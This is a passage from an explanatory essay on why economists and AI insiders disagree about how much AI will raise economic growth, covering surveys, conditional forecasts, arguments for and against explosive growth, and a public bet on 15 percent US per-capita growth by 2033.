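The question doesn't define "substantial". Olivier Blanchard, who agreed, thought it more likely than not that AI would add at least half a percentage point to productivity growth. An AI insider who expects 15 percent growth would also agree, so we can't infer from these answers how fast growth would be.

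Forecasts also depend on the time horizon. An older Kent Clark Center poll asked about the period 10 to 30 years ahead. Eric Maskin of Harvard expected AI to raise growth very substantially eventually, though perhaps not within ten years. The Chicago economist Richard Thaler asked why AI should raise growth if the internet and smartphones hadn't.

In October 2026 the Financial Times polled 94 economists in Asia, Europe and the United States. According to *FT调查* (2026), on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, 54 percent expected many or nearly all of the G20 economies to gain significantly from AI within a decade. That suggests economists expect the benefits to spread beyond the countries that build the leading models, although "significantly" is vague.

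### Is the disagreement about AI or about economics?

Two people can disagree about future growth because they expect different AI, or because they expect the same AI to have different effects. The Forecasting Research Institute's conditional forecasts make it possible to separate the two. Economists' median growth forecasts for 2025–2029 were 2.0, 2.6 and 3.3 percent under slow, moderate and rapid progress. Weighting these by the average economist's probabilities gives

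0.39 × 2.0 + 0.47 × 2.6 + 0.14 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5 percent

which matches their overall forecast. The next table changes the probabilities, the effect of rapid AI, or both.

| Chance of rapid AI | Expected growth if rapid AI brings 3.3% | If it brings 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 14% (average economist) | 2.5% | 6.2% |
| 49% (Bayesian Investor) | 2.9% | 16% |

How much a higher chance of rapid AI raises a growth forecast depends on how much growth the forecaster expects rapid AI to bring. More than tripling that chance adds only 0.4 percentage points for someone who shares the economists' view of growth, but about 10 for someone who expects rapid AI to bring 30 percent growth.

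This helps explain two findings that seem to conflict. Cunningham concluded from published forecasts that the dispute is mainly about how fast AI will improve. But Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about the effects of a given level of AI accounted for 16.1 percent of the spread in economists' growth forecasts for 2030, and disagreement about AI progress for 0.3 percent. Most of the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty.

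The 0.3 percent applies to a group that mostly expects rapid AI progress to add about one percentage point to growth. It doesn't explain why economists and AI insiders disagree, because the survey reached few people with the insiders' most extreme views. The survey's scenarios were also broad, so two economists who assumed rapid progress may have imagined different AI. Many of the estimates in Cunningham's collection are based on AI like today's and might be higher if they were based on AGI.

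New data could settle parts of the dispute. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) divides it into three questions: whether AI can do hard tasks such as diagnosing a patient, whether regulation and habit will keep companies from using it, and whether it can automate research. For example, if AI stays limited to easy tasks, copywriters' wages should fall while nurses' hold up. If regulation and habit are weak obstacles, AI should spread quickly even in health care. If AI automates research, discoveries should start to grow with spending on compute rather than with the number of scientists. In May 2026 AI Frontiers thought the skeptics were ahead on all three questions. OpenAI's mathematical results, which bear on the research question, came later, in October.

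### The case for explosive growth

In 2023 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, then researchers at Epoch AI, reviewed the arguments for explosive growth. They put the chance of it by 2100 at about 50 percent if people develop AI that can broadly replace human labor, according to Karger and colleagues. The main reasons, described in earlier sections, are that people could expand the labor supply by building more AI and that AI would speed up research.

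Erdil and Besiroglu went no higher than 50 percent because regulation, physical limits or the difficulty of making AI do what people want could prevent the acceleration. Their estimate assumes that AI of this kind arrives, so a reader who thinks there is an 80 percent chance of that by 2100 would put the overall probability of the acceleration at 40 percent.

One argument against this estimate is that few of the economists surveyed expected anything like explosive growth, even when they assumed AI that could do most work. But they may not have worked through the implications of such AI. In standard growth models, replacing nearly all labor has very large effects unless bottlenecks or slow investment prevent them, so a forecast of 3.5 percent growth requires strong obstacles that last for decades.

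Erdil and Besiroglu have tended to expect full automation later than many people in the AI industry do. In a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the host asked Erdil why automating all remote work should take another 30 years. Besiroglu was more optimistic, by about five years or 20 percent. Erdil has since shortened his estimate considerably. In Dwarkesh Patel's "AI researchers debate what we should do next" (November 2026), Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. He also saw about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

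Erdil and his colleague Matthew Barnett share much of the same research but disagree about dates. In a discussion published by Epoch AI, their timelines for milestones such as sustained growth above 5 percent differed by a factor of two or three.

### The case against it within 15 years

Moll and Imas accept that explosive growth is possible in theory, and they think an explosion in AI's abilities has already begun. Their baseline of 4 to 5 percent growth covers only the next 10 to 15 years. They make no claim about 2080 or 2100, so Erdil and Besiroglu could also be right.

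They argue that double-digit growth requires five assumptions to hold together. Each has a possible reply.

- **Machines take over work quickly throughout the economy.** Electrification took about 40 years and computerization about 20, by AI Frontiers' count. AI might spread faster because it can help with its own adoption, for example by preparing the documents that regulators require.
- **People keep spending heavily on what machines produce.** They might instead spend more on personal contact, messy jobs that machines can't do, or scarce physical goods. This is the argument for a σ below 1, and it becomes weaker as machines learn to do more of the remaining work.
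- **Somebody buys the output, and companies invest to produce it.** If machines are profitable enough, investment in more machines can itself be a large source of demand. That works only as long as investors expect to sell what the machines will eventually make.
- **AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.** A single attack that cost 5 percent of output would reduce 15 percent growth to about 9 percent that year, but growth could recover the next year. Only repeated or very damaging attacks would prevent fast growth for long.
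- **AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.** Double-digit growth may not need this. Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios reach it through automation and heavy investment in machines, without any general improvement in technology.

A list of requirements can make an outcome look less likely than it is. If five assumptions each had a 70 percent chance and were independent, all five would hold only 17 percent of the time. But these assumptions are linked, since AI that can automate research could probably automate many other jobs too, so the joint probability could be well above 17 percent.

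Moll and Imas also recommend thinking about levels before growth rates. They expect most people would find it hard to believe that Americans will be ten times as rich in 15 years, which is what growth of 16.6 percent a year means. If growth stayed at 2 percent for the first five years, it would have to average 25 percent over the next ten to reach the same level.

This is a good argument against *sustained* double-digit growth, but a weaker one against a late acceleration. If growth were 3 percent for twelve years and 15 percent for the next three, incomes would slightly more than double. Moll and Imas consider a doubling in 15 years massive but reasonable. Growth would average 5.3 percent, close to their baseline, even though annual growth had reached double digits.

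They suggest that AI insiders overestimate growth because they extrapolate from their own surroundings, want to believe in it, or find the mathematics of growth theory attractive. Economists have biases too, since all their data come from economies that needed human workers, and we can't tell from either group's biases which one is right.

### Why debate hasn't closed the gap

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts to estimate the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2100. The median superforecaster's answer was 5 percent, and the median AI expert's was 25 percent. Participants then read one another's arguments, and the institute rewarded them for predicting the other group's answers. The superforecasters' median fell to 2.5 percent, and the AI experts' median did not change.

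The institute then had 22 people with opposing views on AI spend 20 to 80 hours each studying the other side's arguments, but their forecasts still didn't converge. Asterisk attributes this to the arguments being weak compared with what people already believed. Two people can react correctly to the same evidence and still disagree. If the evidence is twice as likely to appear when explosive growth is coming as when it isn't, someone who gave such growth a 5 percent probability should raise it to 9.5 percent, and someone who gave it 25 percent should raise it to 40 percent.

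### The 2033 wager

In August 2026 Moll and four others bet on whether US GDP per person, adjusted for inflation, will rise by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033. The terms are in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026).

| Expects such growth | Stake | Doesn't expect it | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
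| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

GDP per person has to be 15 percent above its highest level in any quarter up to a year earlier, so a recovery from a recession doesn't count by itself. If output per person fell by 10 percent and then rose by 17 percent, it would be only 5 percent above the old peak.

Even the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario might not be enough for Moll and Ho to lose their wager. Its 15.4 percent GDP growth in 2030 would be about 14.8 percent per person if the population grew by half a percent. A slow start also favors Moll and Ho, because explosive growth that began in 2035 would come too late.

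At odds of four to one, a bet on fast growth breaks even if its probability is 20 percent:

0.20 × $4 = 0.80 × $1

If the bettors cared only about expected winnings, those betting on fast growth would have to think its probability was at least 20 percent, and those betting against it at most 20 percent. The odds don't show whether MacAskill's estimate is 21 percent or 80 percent, or whether Moll's is 19 percent or 0.1 percent.

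Money may also be worth less to the bettors in a world of explosive growth. If fast growth doubled everyone's income and so halved the value of another dollar, the $4 prize would be worth only as much as $2 today, and the break-even probability would rise from 20 to 33 percent. For someone who expected AI to take their income, it would fall below 20 percent.

The bettors disagreed publicly under their own names, and a person might also accept a slightly unfavorable bet to draw attention to a view or show confidence in it. If MacAskill wins, Moll will pay the $40,000 to a charity that works on AI safety or other existential risks, so the prize's value depends on how useful such donations would still be. The bettors set no money aside, so each has to trust the others to pay years from now.

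Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* sides with Moll but calls the disagreement genuine. The economist Gad Levanon expects growth of 3 to 4 percent a year through 2031 if there is no recession, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026). That would be unusually fast for the United States, but Moll and Ho would still win the bet.
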